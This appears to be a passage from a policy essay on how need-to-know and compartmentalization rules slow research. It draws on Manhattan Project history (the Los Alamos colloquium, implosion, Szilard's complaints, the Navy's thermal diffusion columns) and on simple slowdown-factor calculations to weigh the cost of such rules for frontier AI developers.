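# How Need-to-Know Rules Slow Research, and What They Would Cost Frontier AI Developers

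## What need-to-know rules are and how their cost can be measured

Need-to-know is a security rule that lets people see a piece of information only if their current task requires it, whatever their rank. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and companies with trade secrets use it. It is the usual rule for compartmentalization, which means dividing an organization's information into parts and giving each person access to only some of them. This limits the damage that any one spy or careless employee can do. It also slows research, because researchers make progress largely by using each other's results.

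The size of the slowdown from need-to-know rules now matters to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), made compartmentalization the "central organizing principle" for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. At the upper end of their scale of five insight security levels, they expect "substantial restrictions on ordinary research practices". How much these restrictions would slow research depends mostly on how people and organizations work, and much of the evidence on this is older than the AI industry.

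### Who may see what

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is a standard statement of the need-to-know rule for US government secrets. It allows a person to see classified information only if an agency head or a delegate has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the information. Eligibility, usually called a clearance, is an official judgement that a person is trustworthy enough to receive secrets, and it carries over from one task to the next. Need-to-know is a judgement about whether a particular person requires particular information to perform or assist in an authorized government function. The holder of the information must decide this before sharing it. The holder therefore has to guess what would help someone else's work, and the person asking must already suspect that there is something to ask for.

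A compartment is a body of information with its own list of people who may see it. A stricter American variant, the special access program, limits access more tightly than is usual for information at the same classification level. Under Obama's order, only a handful of senior officials may create these programs, and they must keep the number "at an absolute minimum". Unless a statute requires the program, they must also find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access criteria will not protect it.

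An imaginary laboratory employs 100 people to design a jet engine. Twenty are cooks, drivers and clerks without clearances. The other 80 are engineers with clearances, with one team of 20 each for the compressor, the combustor, the turbine and the controls. One of the laboratory's secrets is the recipe for the alloy in the turbine blades.

| Rule in force | Who may read the alloy recipe | Readers |
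|---|---|---|
| A guarded gate and nothing else | Everyone on the payroll | 100 |
| Clearance alone | Every engineer | 80 |
| Need-to-know | The turbine team, and four combustor engineers who must know how much heat the blades can stand | 24 |
| Compartment | The people on the alloy list | 10 |
| Special access program | People on a shorter list who have passed extra vetting and work in a separate locked room | 5 |

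The head of the controls team outranks most of the 24 readers in the third row and still may not read the recipe.

With clearance alone, any two of the 80 engineers may discuss their work, which makes 3,160 possible pairs. If they may discuss it only within their own teams, 760 pairs remain, or 24 percent. A spy with one engineer's access can then reach only about a quarter of the files, so the same restriction protects files and limits discussion. Most of the 2,400 lost pairs would have had little to tell each other, though nobody can say beforehand which ones. The loss of useful conversation is therefore surely much smaller than three quarters. Security officials also care about combinations of information. The President's order lets them classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something that no single item does, and researchers are often looking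 for that sort of collection.

### The outer fence and internal walls

The gate in the first row of the table is part of an outer fence, the barrier between an organization and the outside world. The lower rows add internal walls, which are barriers to information between people in the same organization or project. An organization can have a strong outer fence and few internal walls.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb for America's wartime Manhattan Project, came close to that. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, a wire fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, a second fence surrounded the whole community, and censors read personal mail from December 1943. Inside, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave written material to anyone it would help work more effectively and left conversation unregulated, although General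 Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, wanted less talk. Two scientists with authorized access, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, neither aware of the other.

The distinction matters for reading the evidence because people call both barriers "secrecy." The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how both were imposed on American uranium research within a few months of each other. A committee formed in April 1940 persuaded most scientists to withhold papers on uranium fission, which restricted what outsiders could learn about the whole field. From June, the government's uranium committee came under rules that required "strict compartmentalization" within the work itself. A study of withheld papers can measure what outsiders lose, and perhaps what insiders lose when outsiders can no longer correct or extend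 their work. It is little help in estimating what is lost when a turbine engineer may not read the combustor team's files. The success of a laboratory like Los Alamos is also weak evidence that internal barriers are harmless, since it had so few of them.

### Why "assume breach" leads to walls

Perimeter defenses are enough only if the adversary is outside them. The security doctrine "assume breach" means designing a system as if an intruder were already inside. In its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), the US National Security Agency tells network operators to work "under the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment" and to refuse access by default.

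NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) gives an example of how internal walls limit theft. An attacker has taken over an employee's device, or is an employee. On an ordinary network, the attacker can explore, gain higher privileges, move between machines and end up with vast stores of data. On a network divided into segments, the attacker can pass every identity check and still reach only what the employee's role allows. In the jet engine laboratory, a thief with a turbine engineer's password would get the turbine files and little else. The agency accepts that some compromise still occurs, and aims to limit the damage and notice it sooner. It also warns that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always assuming a breach, and that the benefits would then fade.

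The reasoning is older than computer networks. The Manhattan Project hired thousands of people of every background, and according to the National Counterintelligence Center, its leaders assumed that some spies might get past the clearance procedure. They also assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would eventually learn of the program and use espionage to find out more.

Network segments limit what an account can reach, but not what employees tell each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some algorithmic insights. A developer that assumes a breach and wants to protect its insights therefore has to separate its machines and also limit what employees learn from each other, and those limits on employees are likely to account for most of the cost to research.

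Need-to-know rules cannot protect what an intruder has already copied. The clearest case is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and are enough to run a copy of it. If an intruder copied them last month, access rules introduced this month won't stop that copy from working. The rules can still protect the next model and any insights the intruder has not yet seen. For a developer that believes it has been breached, the benefit of the rules therefore depends on how much of its advantage lies in future work, but the rules start to slow research immediately.

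### The slowdown factor

Putting a number on that cost takes a unit. The slowdown factor is the time a piece of research takes under the restrictions divided by the time it would take without them. A project that needs 13 months behind walls and would have needed 10 in the open has a factor of 1.3. To convert the factor into time lost, divide the calendar time by it:

months of progress per year = 12 ÷ slowdown factor

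At a factor of 1.3, 12 months of work yield about 9.2 months of progress, a loss of about 2.8 months each year.

The factor applies to the whole project, so a rule that doubles the time for a tenth of the work and leaves the rest unchanged gives a factor of only 1.1. It also misses some of the waste. If two teams unknowingly solve the same problem at the same time, the laboratory pays an extra team's salaries, but the project may still finish on the same day. Ideas that nobody ever has are even harder to account for, because there is no delay to measure. The best one can do is choose a goal and estimate when the open laboratory would have reached it.

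### How restriction can slow research

*Keeping Organizational Secrets* (Liebeskind, 1997) sorts the ways firms keep knowledge from rivals into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation, and concludes that secrecy by these means is "both difficult and costly". A rule may confine an employee to one part of the building and to certain colleagues, and isolation keeps whole groups apart. Compensation schemes make it expensive to leave or betray the firm, for instance through shares or a pension that the employee forfeits by leaving early. These schemes cost the firm money but don't stop employees from talking to each other, so they hardly affect the slowdown factor. They also don't protect against a stolen password, so a developer that assumes a breach has to restrict access to its files as well.

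Rules and isolation can slow research in several ways:

- Two groups do the same work because neither may learn what the other is doing.
- A group works in the wrong direction because it cannot see the purpose of its task, or the result elsewhere that would have redirected it.
- Two halves of an idea sit in separate compartments, and nobody who holds one half ever meets the other.
- An error survives because the people who would have noticed it may not look at the work.
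- Requests for access, clearance checks and special handling make people wait.
- Researchers who cannot see what their work is for, or cannot discuss it with their peers, lose interest, leave or never join.

Liebeskind expected firms to use secrecy sparingly because of its drawbacks. If a firm keeps its restrictions on sharing information internally, that is therefore some sign that they are worth having. But such a firm is judging the threat from commercial rivals, and a developer that fears a foreign intelligence service may need far more restrictions.

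### Why the cost is hard to measure

Organizational secrecy is central to national security, business and technology, but as recently as 2024, *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy) described its effects as "largely unknown".

The obvious way to measure the cost is to ask the people involved. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) reports interviews with staff at HP Labs, the research unit of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, which mostly kept information open among its own employees. The researchers expected to hear that restrictions led to worse decisions or less creativity, but the staff talked more often about delay. In one software project, managers put identifying tags into each copy of the source code so they could trace a leak, which held up distribution and lengthened the project. Delay may be the main cost, but it is also the one people can see, whereas an engineer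 can't tell an interviewer about a useful idea they never heard. The evidence also comes from only five people at one site, including the lab director who had given the researchers access.

Participants also have a stake in whether the rules seem harmful, and this can shape what they remember. Security chiefs who set the rules have reason to remember less harm than scientists who resented them. Groves was responsible for both the secrecy and the speed of the bomb project, so admitting that secrecy had slowed the work would have reflected badly on his own management.

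Researchers tend to study projects that succeeded. The HP researchers chose their laboratory partly because it had operated successfully for more than half a century, which they took as a sign that its protective practices were good. The Manhattan Project and the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive aircraft design group, attract historians for a similar reason. If need-to-know rules had caused other projects to fail, these famous cases would not show it.

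Failures in classified programs are also hard to find. The President's order forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or error, but a failed weapons project may contain genuine secrets, and those can stay classified for up to 25 years, in some cases longer. For the most sensitive special access programs, an agency head may deny access to everyone in the office that oversees classification except its director. Agencies do have to report what the classification system costs them. They can add up what they spend on guards, safes and background checks, but not what they lose when a discovery isn't made.

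Nobody has run the same large project twice, once with need-to-know rules and once without, and two different projects differ in their people, budgets and problems as well as in their secrecy. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that restricts information for some groups and not for others, so that the two can be compared. Wars and government orders sometimes provide one, but they seldom divide a single laboratory. More often they cut off a country, a field or an inventor from everyone else, so the cleanest comparisons tend to measure the effect of restricting information between insiders and outsiders, rather than among colleagues.

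## Groves's walls and the open colloquium at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project came close to running two information policies inside one organization. General Groves enforced need-to-know strictly at most of its sites, but at Los Alamos any qualified scientist could hear about nearly everything the laboratory was doing. The comparison is imperfect because the restricted sites were mostly developing and running factories, Los Alamos was designing a weapon, and they employed different people. But scientists and officers argued at the time about how much the restrictions were harming the work, and detailed records of the rules survive.

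### How Groves divided the project

Uranium research was already compartmentalized when the Army took over in 1942, and the Army extended the practice to almost everything else. Its regulations called for small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss each other's work. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, officials cut up factory blueprints so that no recipient could infer much about the whole, forbade suppliers to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium isotopes, they gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product.

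Written agreements listed what people at different sites could tell each other. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists were developing the reactors, then called piles, that would make plutonium. They agreed to exchange only information that would benefit the work at both laboratories. Read literally, this rule barred answers that would help only the laboratory asking, which probably included many useful ones.

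According to *Manhattan District History*, the official history of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the agreement allowed named representatives to write to each other and those from Los Alamos to visit Chicago. They could discuss the chemistry and metallurgy of uranium and plutonium, certain nuclear properties, and the delivery of small experimental samples. They could not discuss the design of weapons, the design or operation of production piles, or the schedule for large-scale production, although three people at Los Alamos were to know the estimates. Anyone else needed special permission from Groves's office to visit. Even Richard Tolman, the physicist who advised Groves, worried that the rules were "perhaps not quite as liberal as may later prove warranted".

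### Groves's case for walls

In his memoir, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and claimed that it "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". He argued that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. In effect, he believed that compartmentalization brought the slowdown factor below 1.

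The argument rests on a view of how academic scientists behave when left alone, which Groves explained to the journalist Stephane Groueff in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project. Groves said a university physicist could succeed just as well by proving that something was impossible, whereas the bomb had to work. On his first visit to Chicago, he found five competing proposals for cooling the pile and cut them to two by the end of the morning, with helium the clear favorite, because "we had to get our teeth into something". He told Percival Keith, the engineer in charge of designing a plant to separate uranium by gaseous diffusion, "I know the overall picture, which you don't." When he wanted a fact, he telephoned the person who knew it, bypassing that person's managers. Groves could therefore get information from any compartment, but people in different compartments often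 needed his permission to talk to each other.

Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves regarded the scientists' contributions as crucial but as only one of many critical components. Somebody had to coordinate the laboratories, contractors and factories, and the walls between them left that job to Groves, so they served management as well as security. The walls also had political effects. When the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition about the bomb in 1945, the policy limited how many people could sign because, as the Nuclear Museum points out, many employees did not know they were making one.

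The cooling decision reflects badly on this way of working. Groves acknowledged that the project later went back to water. Szilard's *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), a memorandum for a meeting with the head of American war research, gave a fuller and angrier account. His Chicago colleague Eugene Wigner had kept working on a water-cooled design with the help of a single engineer. A directive of September 1942 told the laboratory to drop cooling systems that could not deliver usable quantities of plutonium by the spring of 1944. According to Szilard, the water-cooled design was available only because people disobeyed. DuPont, which built the production piles, adopted it early in 1943.

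Szilard was hostile to Groves's rules, and his own proposal for cooling with liquid bismuth had been passed over. Still, the project seems to have gained in this case from people who looked beyond their assigned work. A manager can also tell people what to work on without hiding from them what everyone else is doing, a distinction Groves did not make. Groves would presumably have answered that knowing about a more interesting problem is distracting. That may be so, but it would justify restricting information only if ordinary supervision could not keep people on their task.

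### The bargain inside the fence

Many of the scientists Oppenheimer hoped to recruit had already done secret war work and, according to Hawkins and colleagues, came away "convinced of the evils of obstructing the normal flow of information". Their objection was partly a matter of taste, but it also had a practical basis. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems together to design a bomb, and nobody could foresee many of those problems until the work was well under way. It is harder to judge who needs to know what when research is less predictable.

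The two sides agreed that the scientists would have freedom inside the laboratory in exchange for harsher restrictions on outside contact than might otherwise have seemed necessary. This was a large part of why the laboratory was put on a remote mesa in New Mexico. For a year and a half, its staff could not travel beyond a small local area or meet acquaintances from outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. In return, Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy within the laboratory, which guaranteed that officers would not control what scientists told each other.

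Groves also gave up a plan to put the scientists in uniform. Atomic Archive's *Oppenheimer and Groves* recounts how two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, objected that a military laboratory would be a bad place to do research. Groves and James Conant, a senior scientific administrator, then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never militarized it.

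Oppenheimer made concessions as well. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's memorandum of 21 June 1943 as an attempt to find a middle ground between the total exchange that most scientists preferred and Groves's compartmentalization. Group leaders could give someone access to a particular piece of information, while division leaders could give any cleared person general access by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of those with general access. Los Alamos therefore kept a loose form of need-to-know for documents, but the decision was made by a scientist who understood the work and needed only to believe that the document would help.

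### The colloquium

The most controversial part of the arrangement was a weekly meeting. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, traces it to a suggestion by Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division. The laboratory's governing board put the physicist Edward Teller in charge, and the meetings began in May 1943. Usually a group leader described the group's work and where it was stuck. Haskell Sheinberg, a veteran of the laboratory, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that speakers always finished with their major problems and the question "who can help me?" Ben Diven, another veteran, says that someone outside the group very often had an idea that proved important.

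Only "staff members" (people with scientific degrees or equivalent training in their field) could attend the colloquium. The laboratory assumed they could contribute to a general technical discussion or learn from one. Diven supposed there were some hundreds of them. Excluding technicians was part of the compromise with Groves.

Groves considered the colloquium a major hazard, with some reason. Hawkins and colleagues concede that regular attendance would give anyone "a generally complete and accurate picture" of the laboratory's problems and progress, which was the colloquium's purpose. Oppenheimer answered that people who understood the work would also understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves eventually allowed the meetings for the sake of morale and unity, but he forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge. Speakers also censored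 themselves a little. They tended to skip matters of little scientific interest but great military value, and when they could not, they sometimes left out the numbers.

It is hard to say how much the colloquium contributed to the physics. Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the history in 1946, called it "the least easy to justify" of the laboratory's channels from a narrowly technical point of view. He thought most technical information traveled through divisional seminars, reports and informal conversation, and valued the colloquium mainly for the sense of common effort it created. He had also administered security for the laboratory, so he knew the security risks of the meetings. The veterans were speaking many years later and gave no examples. Hawkins is probably the better witness on the routine flow of information, but an official history compiled from files could easily miss a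 chance remark that saved someone a month of work.

### Condon's resignation and the walls that stayed up

Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned on 26 April 1943, before any of this took shape. A physicist who had directed research at Westinghouse, he had been at Los Alamos for about a month. He wrote to Oppenheimer that the security policy meant attempting a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". He found the policy morbidly depressing and thought he would be more use to the war effort back at Westinghouse. According to Seidel, Condon chiefly feared that the rules would prevent effective contact with the other parts of the project.

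Condon resigned before the first colloquium and two months before Oppenheimer's memorandum, so his resignation is evidence about the system Groves wanted, not the one Oppenheimer obtained. The policy may not have been his only reason for leaving, since Hawkins and colleagues mention that he had never fully decided to stay. His departure was still a serious loss, because very few people in the country had experience running a large research laboratory, and Oppenheimer never managed to replace him.

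Condon's fear about the other sites was justified. To plan its research, Los Alamos had to know when the plants would deliver uranium and plutonium, how much, and in what form. The estimates it received during the first summer were "vague, incomplete, and contradictory". The governing board said that scheduling was impossible and unnecessary delays were certain. It pressed for a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, and in November 1943 it obtained permission for Oppenheimer to visit. Things improved only when material began to arrive the next spring.

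Groves had reason to guard these figures, because an enemy could have used them to estimate roughly when to expect the first bomb and how many might follow. The board had an interest in complaining, and Hawkins does not estimate the length of the delay. But the board complained at the time and about a specific missing fact, so its complaint is better evidence of the harm secrecy did than most recollections are.

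### Implosion

The invention of implosion shows what Los Alamos gained from openness. A nuclear bomb has to bring its material together before stray neutrons set off the chain reaction, or it will blow itself apart early and waste most of its energy. The obvious method was a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Implosion surrounds a sphere of material with high explosive and squeezes it from all sides at once, which is much faster. The Trinity test of July 1945 and the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki both used implosion.

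In April 1943 Los Alamos gave its new scientists a course of lectures on everything then known about the bomb, followed by two weeks of conferences to plan the research. There Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist from the Bureau of Standards, proposed implosion and offered an elementary theory of it. The laboratory treated the idea as a backup and gave Neddermeyer one small group, which fired its first tests at Los Alamos on 4 July, with TNT packed around hollow steel cylinders. Most of the hiring and building in ordnance went to the gun design.

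The work changed direction that autumn, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited. He knew about shaped charges, which focus an explosion so that it can pierce armor. He and William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of ordnance, first advocated a different scheme that used such a charge. Von Neumann was "soon persuaded", in the words of Hawkins and colleagues, that a similar focusing would happen inside an imploding sphere. The phrase implies a conversation, though Hawkins does not say with whom. Rough calculations then suggested that a very large charge could drive the material together before a chain reaction started, even with a strong source of neutrons inside. This led the scientists to realize that the pressure would compress solid metal, which ordinary experience had not prepared them to expect.

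On 28 October 1943 the governing board decided to strengthen the implosion program. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert, began advising it that autumn, joined the staff in February 1944 and took over its administration in April. Meanwhile, photographs of imploding cylinders showed that they were compressing very unevenly, with jets of material racing ahead of the main mass. Plutonium also gave off more neutrons than anyone had expected, and by July the laboratory accepted that a gun would be too slow for it. At that point "not a single experimental result" gave good reason to believe that a plutonium bomb could be made at all. In August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory to make implosion its main problem, with two full divisions working on it.

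| Step | What it depended on | Would strict need-to-know have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neddermeyer's proposal, April 1943 | A briefing on the whole problem for all the scientists | Quite possibly, if he had been assigned to some other part of the bomb |
| Von Neumann's contribution, autumn 1943 | A visitor from other war work who could see the problem and argue about it | It would probably have come later, since someone had to guess that armor-piercing charges were relevant |
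| The governing board's decision, October 1943 | Management | No, since division leaders needed the information anyway |
| Kistiakowsky's arrival, autumn 1943 to April 1944 | Recruitment | No |
| The discovery of jets, winter and spring 1944 | New instruments and better explosives | No |
| The failure of the plutonium gun, July 1944 | New data | No, provided that the bomb's designers saw the measurements |
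| The reorganization, August 1944 | Management, and people who already knew the problem | No, but the new divisions would have started more slowly |

Open discussion mattered most at the beginning, when nobody could have said whose knowledge was relevant. It helped again at the end, because much of the laboratory had been following the implosion results and could switch to the problem without starting from scratch. In between, progress was limited mostly by other things. For about six months the laboratory gave implosion few resources, even though scientists were free to discuss it. As early as the spring or summer of 1943, they discussed electric detonation and explosive lenses, the specially shaped charges that would eventually make the compression even. Both waited about a year because nobody had the techniques to make them work. The plant for casting explosives was due to be in full operation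 in April 1944 but reached a steady pace only in August, largely because hardly anyone with explosives experience was available.

If walls had kept von Neumann and the others from making the connection until the gun failed, Los Alamos would have lost at most roughly nine months of serious work on explosives, timing and measurement. The loss could have been smaller, because Neddermeyer's group was already firing test shots and the laboratory's leaders would have looked hard for alternatives as soon as they saw the neutron measurements. But the first test of the plutonium bomb came only a year after the gun failed, so losing even half that time would have been serious.

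### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard gave a much larger estimate of lost time. Testifying to a congressional committee after the war, he blamed compartmentalization for the failure to realize that uranium-235, the rare light isotope, could be produced in quantities sufficient for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said, and "it" seems to mean the bomb. He said nobody had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard objected to walls between people working on the same problem, but not to secrecy as such. In 1939 he had urged physicists to keep fission results out of the journals.

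His 1944 memorandum identifies the compartments he meant. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were measuring uranium fission while the chemist Harold Urey worked on separating uranium isotopes. From the fall of 1940, the rules forbade groups doing related work from talking freely with each other. The physicists had made the relevant measurements but did not realize that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb small enough to be practical. British physicists, who could discuss both fission and isotope separation with each other, realized this, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

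The British comparison is the strongest evidence for Szilard's view. The two groups had much the same science but different rules, and the British group, whose members could talk to each other, got the answer first. Britain was also at war and being bombed, which may have made its scientists more focused, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

The figure of eighteen months is harder to defend. From the fall of 1940 to the middle of 1941 is about nine months. To reach eighteen, one has to count from June 1940, when the government's uranium committee came under compartmentalization rules, to December 1941, when, as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes, the Americans reorganized the whole program. Szilard may have counted that way, but doing so blames compartmentalization for every month lost in that period, and his own memorandum gives other causes.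 Until December 1941, he wrote, the scientists had too little money and could not make the arrangements they wanted with industrial firms. An earlier answer about the size of the bomb might have brought in more money, so the two causes are hard to separate. But officials had known since November 1939, from the uranium committee's first report, that a bomb was possible, and they had not hurried.

A bomb also required usable amounts of uranium-235 or plutonium, and the timetable at Los Alamos depended on when the factories would deliver them. Saving time on the idea would have produced a bomb sooner only if it had also led to earlier deliveries, and the factories had problems of their own. Gaseous diffusion needed a barrier full of microscopic holes. When Groves first visited Columbia in 1942, the scientists showed him a piece the size of a silver dollar, which they could not make in quantity,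 and said they would solve the problem in two weeks. In February 1944 Szilard still gave the process no better than an even chance.

Nine months is therefore a more reasonable ceiling for this episode than eighteen, and the true delay to the finished bomb was probably shorter. About 70 months passed between the uranium committee's first meeting in October 1939 and the bombing of Hiroshima. If the delay was eighteen months, an open project would have taken 52 months, which gives a slowdown factor of 70 ÷ 52, or about 1.35. If it was nine months, an open project would have taken 61, and the factor is about 1.15. Both figures cover a single missed connection, and need-to-know rules may have caused other delays that nobody noticed.

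Other insiders made the same complaint without giving figures. In December 1942 Compton proposed exempting more responsible people from compartmentalization. British scientists who arrived late that year thought the restrictions already made efficient work impossible. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he still thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and "the loss of precious time".

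### What Fuchs and Hall could pass on

The openness also harmed security. The National Counterintelligence Center rates Soviet espionage at Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945 as the most successful of the wartime period, judged by the usefulness of the information obtained. American agents found Soviet sources at Berkeley and Chicago during the war but learned about those at Los Alamos only afterwards.

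Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the weapons. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, supplied data on implosion and other parts of the design. Neither knew the other was spying, so the Soviet Union could check one account against the other. The Department of Energy describes Hall's material as an important supplement to Fuchs's and confirmation of it. Both men could attend the colloquium because they were on the scientific staff. A spy who attended regularly could learn which approaches had failed, which problems remained and roughly how far along the project was.

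Walls would have kept some of that from them, but probably not the most valuable part. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion and Hall on experiments to measure it, so any sensible need-to-know list for implosion would have included both men. Fuchs was also an established contributor, since by the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer's group was already using British calculations he had worked on. Strict compartments would have cut him off from much of the work on the uranium gun, plutonium metallurgy and other divisions' progress. The Soviet Union would have received a less complete design, but it would still have included the central idea of implosion.

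Walls did not keep spies out of the other sites either. A scientist at Berkeley, which worked mainly on separating uranium, passed on information about the piles, which were chiefly Chicago's business. That fits Szilard's remark that under compartmentalization "significant matters gradually leak through anyway", which weakens both the security case for the walls and his own claim that they did enormous damage. At Los Alamos, David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist, stole classified data for the Soviet Union even though he lacked the scientific standing required to attend the colloquium.

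The limits on leaving Los Alamos may have mattered more than either side of the argument acknowledged. Free talk inside had been acceptable because the people there could hardly ever leave. In August 1944 the laboratory relaxed the travel ban so that its soldiers could visit their families on furlough, and that fall it lifted the restrictions for the staff in general, to general relief, according to Hawkins and colleagues. The most damaging espionage dates from the months that followed. The timing could be coincidence, since by then there was also far more worth stealing, but the laboratory had made it easier to leave while still allowing free talk inside.

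## Work done twice or in the wrong direction

Suppose two groups work on the same problem and neither may see the other's results. One spends a month on a method and finds that it fails. The other has read the same background papers, so it tries the same method and also spends a month finding that it fails. Later the first group starts building on a method that works tolerably well, although the second already has a better one. Neither group could have noticed these mistakes from its own results.

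Successful results have some chance of reaching another group despite the rules, because a manager over both groups will want to use them. Failed experiments mostly stay in the notebooks of the people who ran them, and nobody thinks to ask about them.

### Counting the wasted trials

Suppose the imaginary jet engine laboratory has ten candidate coatings for its turbine blades. Exactly one will survive the heat, all ten look equally likely, and each test takes a month. Two groups start testing, and their manager stops both as soon as either succeeds.

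| How the two groups work | Average months to success | Average tests run | Tests that repeat the other group's | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share results and divide up the list | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| They share nothing, and each picks its own random order | 3.85 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.28 |
| They share nothing, and both go down the list in the same order | 5.5 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 1.83 |

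In the last row, the second group saves no time, since one group alone would also take 5.5 months on average. If the right coating comes last, the two groups run 20 tests, 10 of them repeats, and take ten months instead of the five they would have taken by sharing results. People with similar training tend to try similar coatings first, so real groups probably fall somewhere between the last two rows.

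The example assumes that the second group always has something else worth trying, so a repeated test wastes time as well as money. It also leaves out an obvious remedy. The manager could read both groups' reports and divide the list between them without letting them talk, which is roughly how Groves meant to run the Manhattan Project. This works well for a list of ten coatings, but it is less reliable when the manager has to recognize that one group's result matters to another group's problem.

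### The Navy's columns

In 1940 the physicist Philip Abelson began experimenting with liquid thermal diffusion, a way to separate uranium isotopes. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, Abelson put liquid uranium hexafluoride between two upright pipes, one inside the other. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. The lighter uranium-235 tended to gather near the hot wall, and convection carried it to the top. The government's uranium committee decided that year that the process was not worth pursuing. The Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines, kept paying for it, and in June 1941 Abelson joined the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington.

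For a year the results were poor. On 22 June 1942, a column with a narrower gap between its walls produced a separation of nearly 10 percent, and in July another reached about 20 percent. According to the Naval Research Laboratory (1943), a well-known expert had predicted that such a column would need 100 years to reach equilibrium. The June column got halfway there in about eight hours. By the end of 1942 the whole effort had cost about $64,000.

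By then the Navy was outside the bomb project, because President Roosevelt had ordered its exclusion in March 1942 on the advice of Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. That June a new committee replaced the uranium committee and left out Ross Gunn, Abelson's superior. In its January 1943 report, the Naval Research Laboratory complained that information about the past six months of experiments at Chicago "has been denied to us", and asked for the removal of "the current obstruction".

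The same report shows that the Navy's scientists proposed making uranium with about 1.6 percent uranium-235, a little over twice the natural share, so that the Chicago group could use it to start a chain reaction. They did not know that Chicago had already started one with ordinary uranium a month earlier. Gunn still did not know this when he met Bush on 14 January, and Bush would not give him the reactor data he wanted. The proposal still had some value, because richer uranium would allow a smaller pile, and the Navy needed one that would fit in a ship.

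Early in 1944 Oppenheimer learned that the Navy was building a larger plant, with 102 columns, at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. On 4 March he asked Conant for the Navy's reports, and Conant sent them. Nearly everyone, Oppenheimer included, had been judging each process by whether it could turn natural uranium into bomb material on its own. He now saw that the columns could be useful even if they did only the first small part of the enrichment. Output at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant rose roughly in proportion to the share of uranium-235 in its raw material. On 28 April he told Groves that feeding the plant slightly enriched uranium could raise its production by 30 or 40 percent.

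Groves sent a review committee to Philadelphia on 1 June and approved a full-scale plant, code-named S-50, on 24 June. Builders broke ground at Oak Ridge on 9 July. To save time, they built 21 copies of the Philadelphia plant. The first copy started in September, but leaking pipes limited S-50 to 10.5 pounds of product in October. It reached full operation in March 1945 and made 12,730 pounds in June. S-50 raised the uranium-235 content from 0.71 to 0.89 percent, so each pound of feed contained 25 percent more of the isotope. One official history estimated that this brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week.

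Groves later wrote that if he had appreciated the possibilities of thermal diffusion, the project would have gone ahead with it "much sooner" and built a bigger plant. The time lost can be estimated at roughly a month. With feed 25 percent richer throughout its last six months of wartime production, the electromagnetic plant would have made the same amount of material in 4.8 months, saving about five weeks, of which S-50 did save one. Over the project's 70 months, a month's delay gives a slowdown factor of between 1.01 and 1.02. A bigger thermal diffusion plant would have saved more time, but its columns would have mattered less by the spring of 1945, when the gaseous diffusion plant was supplying much richer feed.

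### Whether the walls were to blame

Need-to-know rules are hard to blame for most of that month, because people who could see both sides had examined the method and rejected it. Thermal diffusion was the first separation process Groves looked into, according to an extract from his memoir in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025). He thought it would need far too much steam and would cost at least two billion dollars as an independent process. He visited the Navy's pilot plant in September 1942 and again in December.

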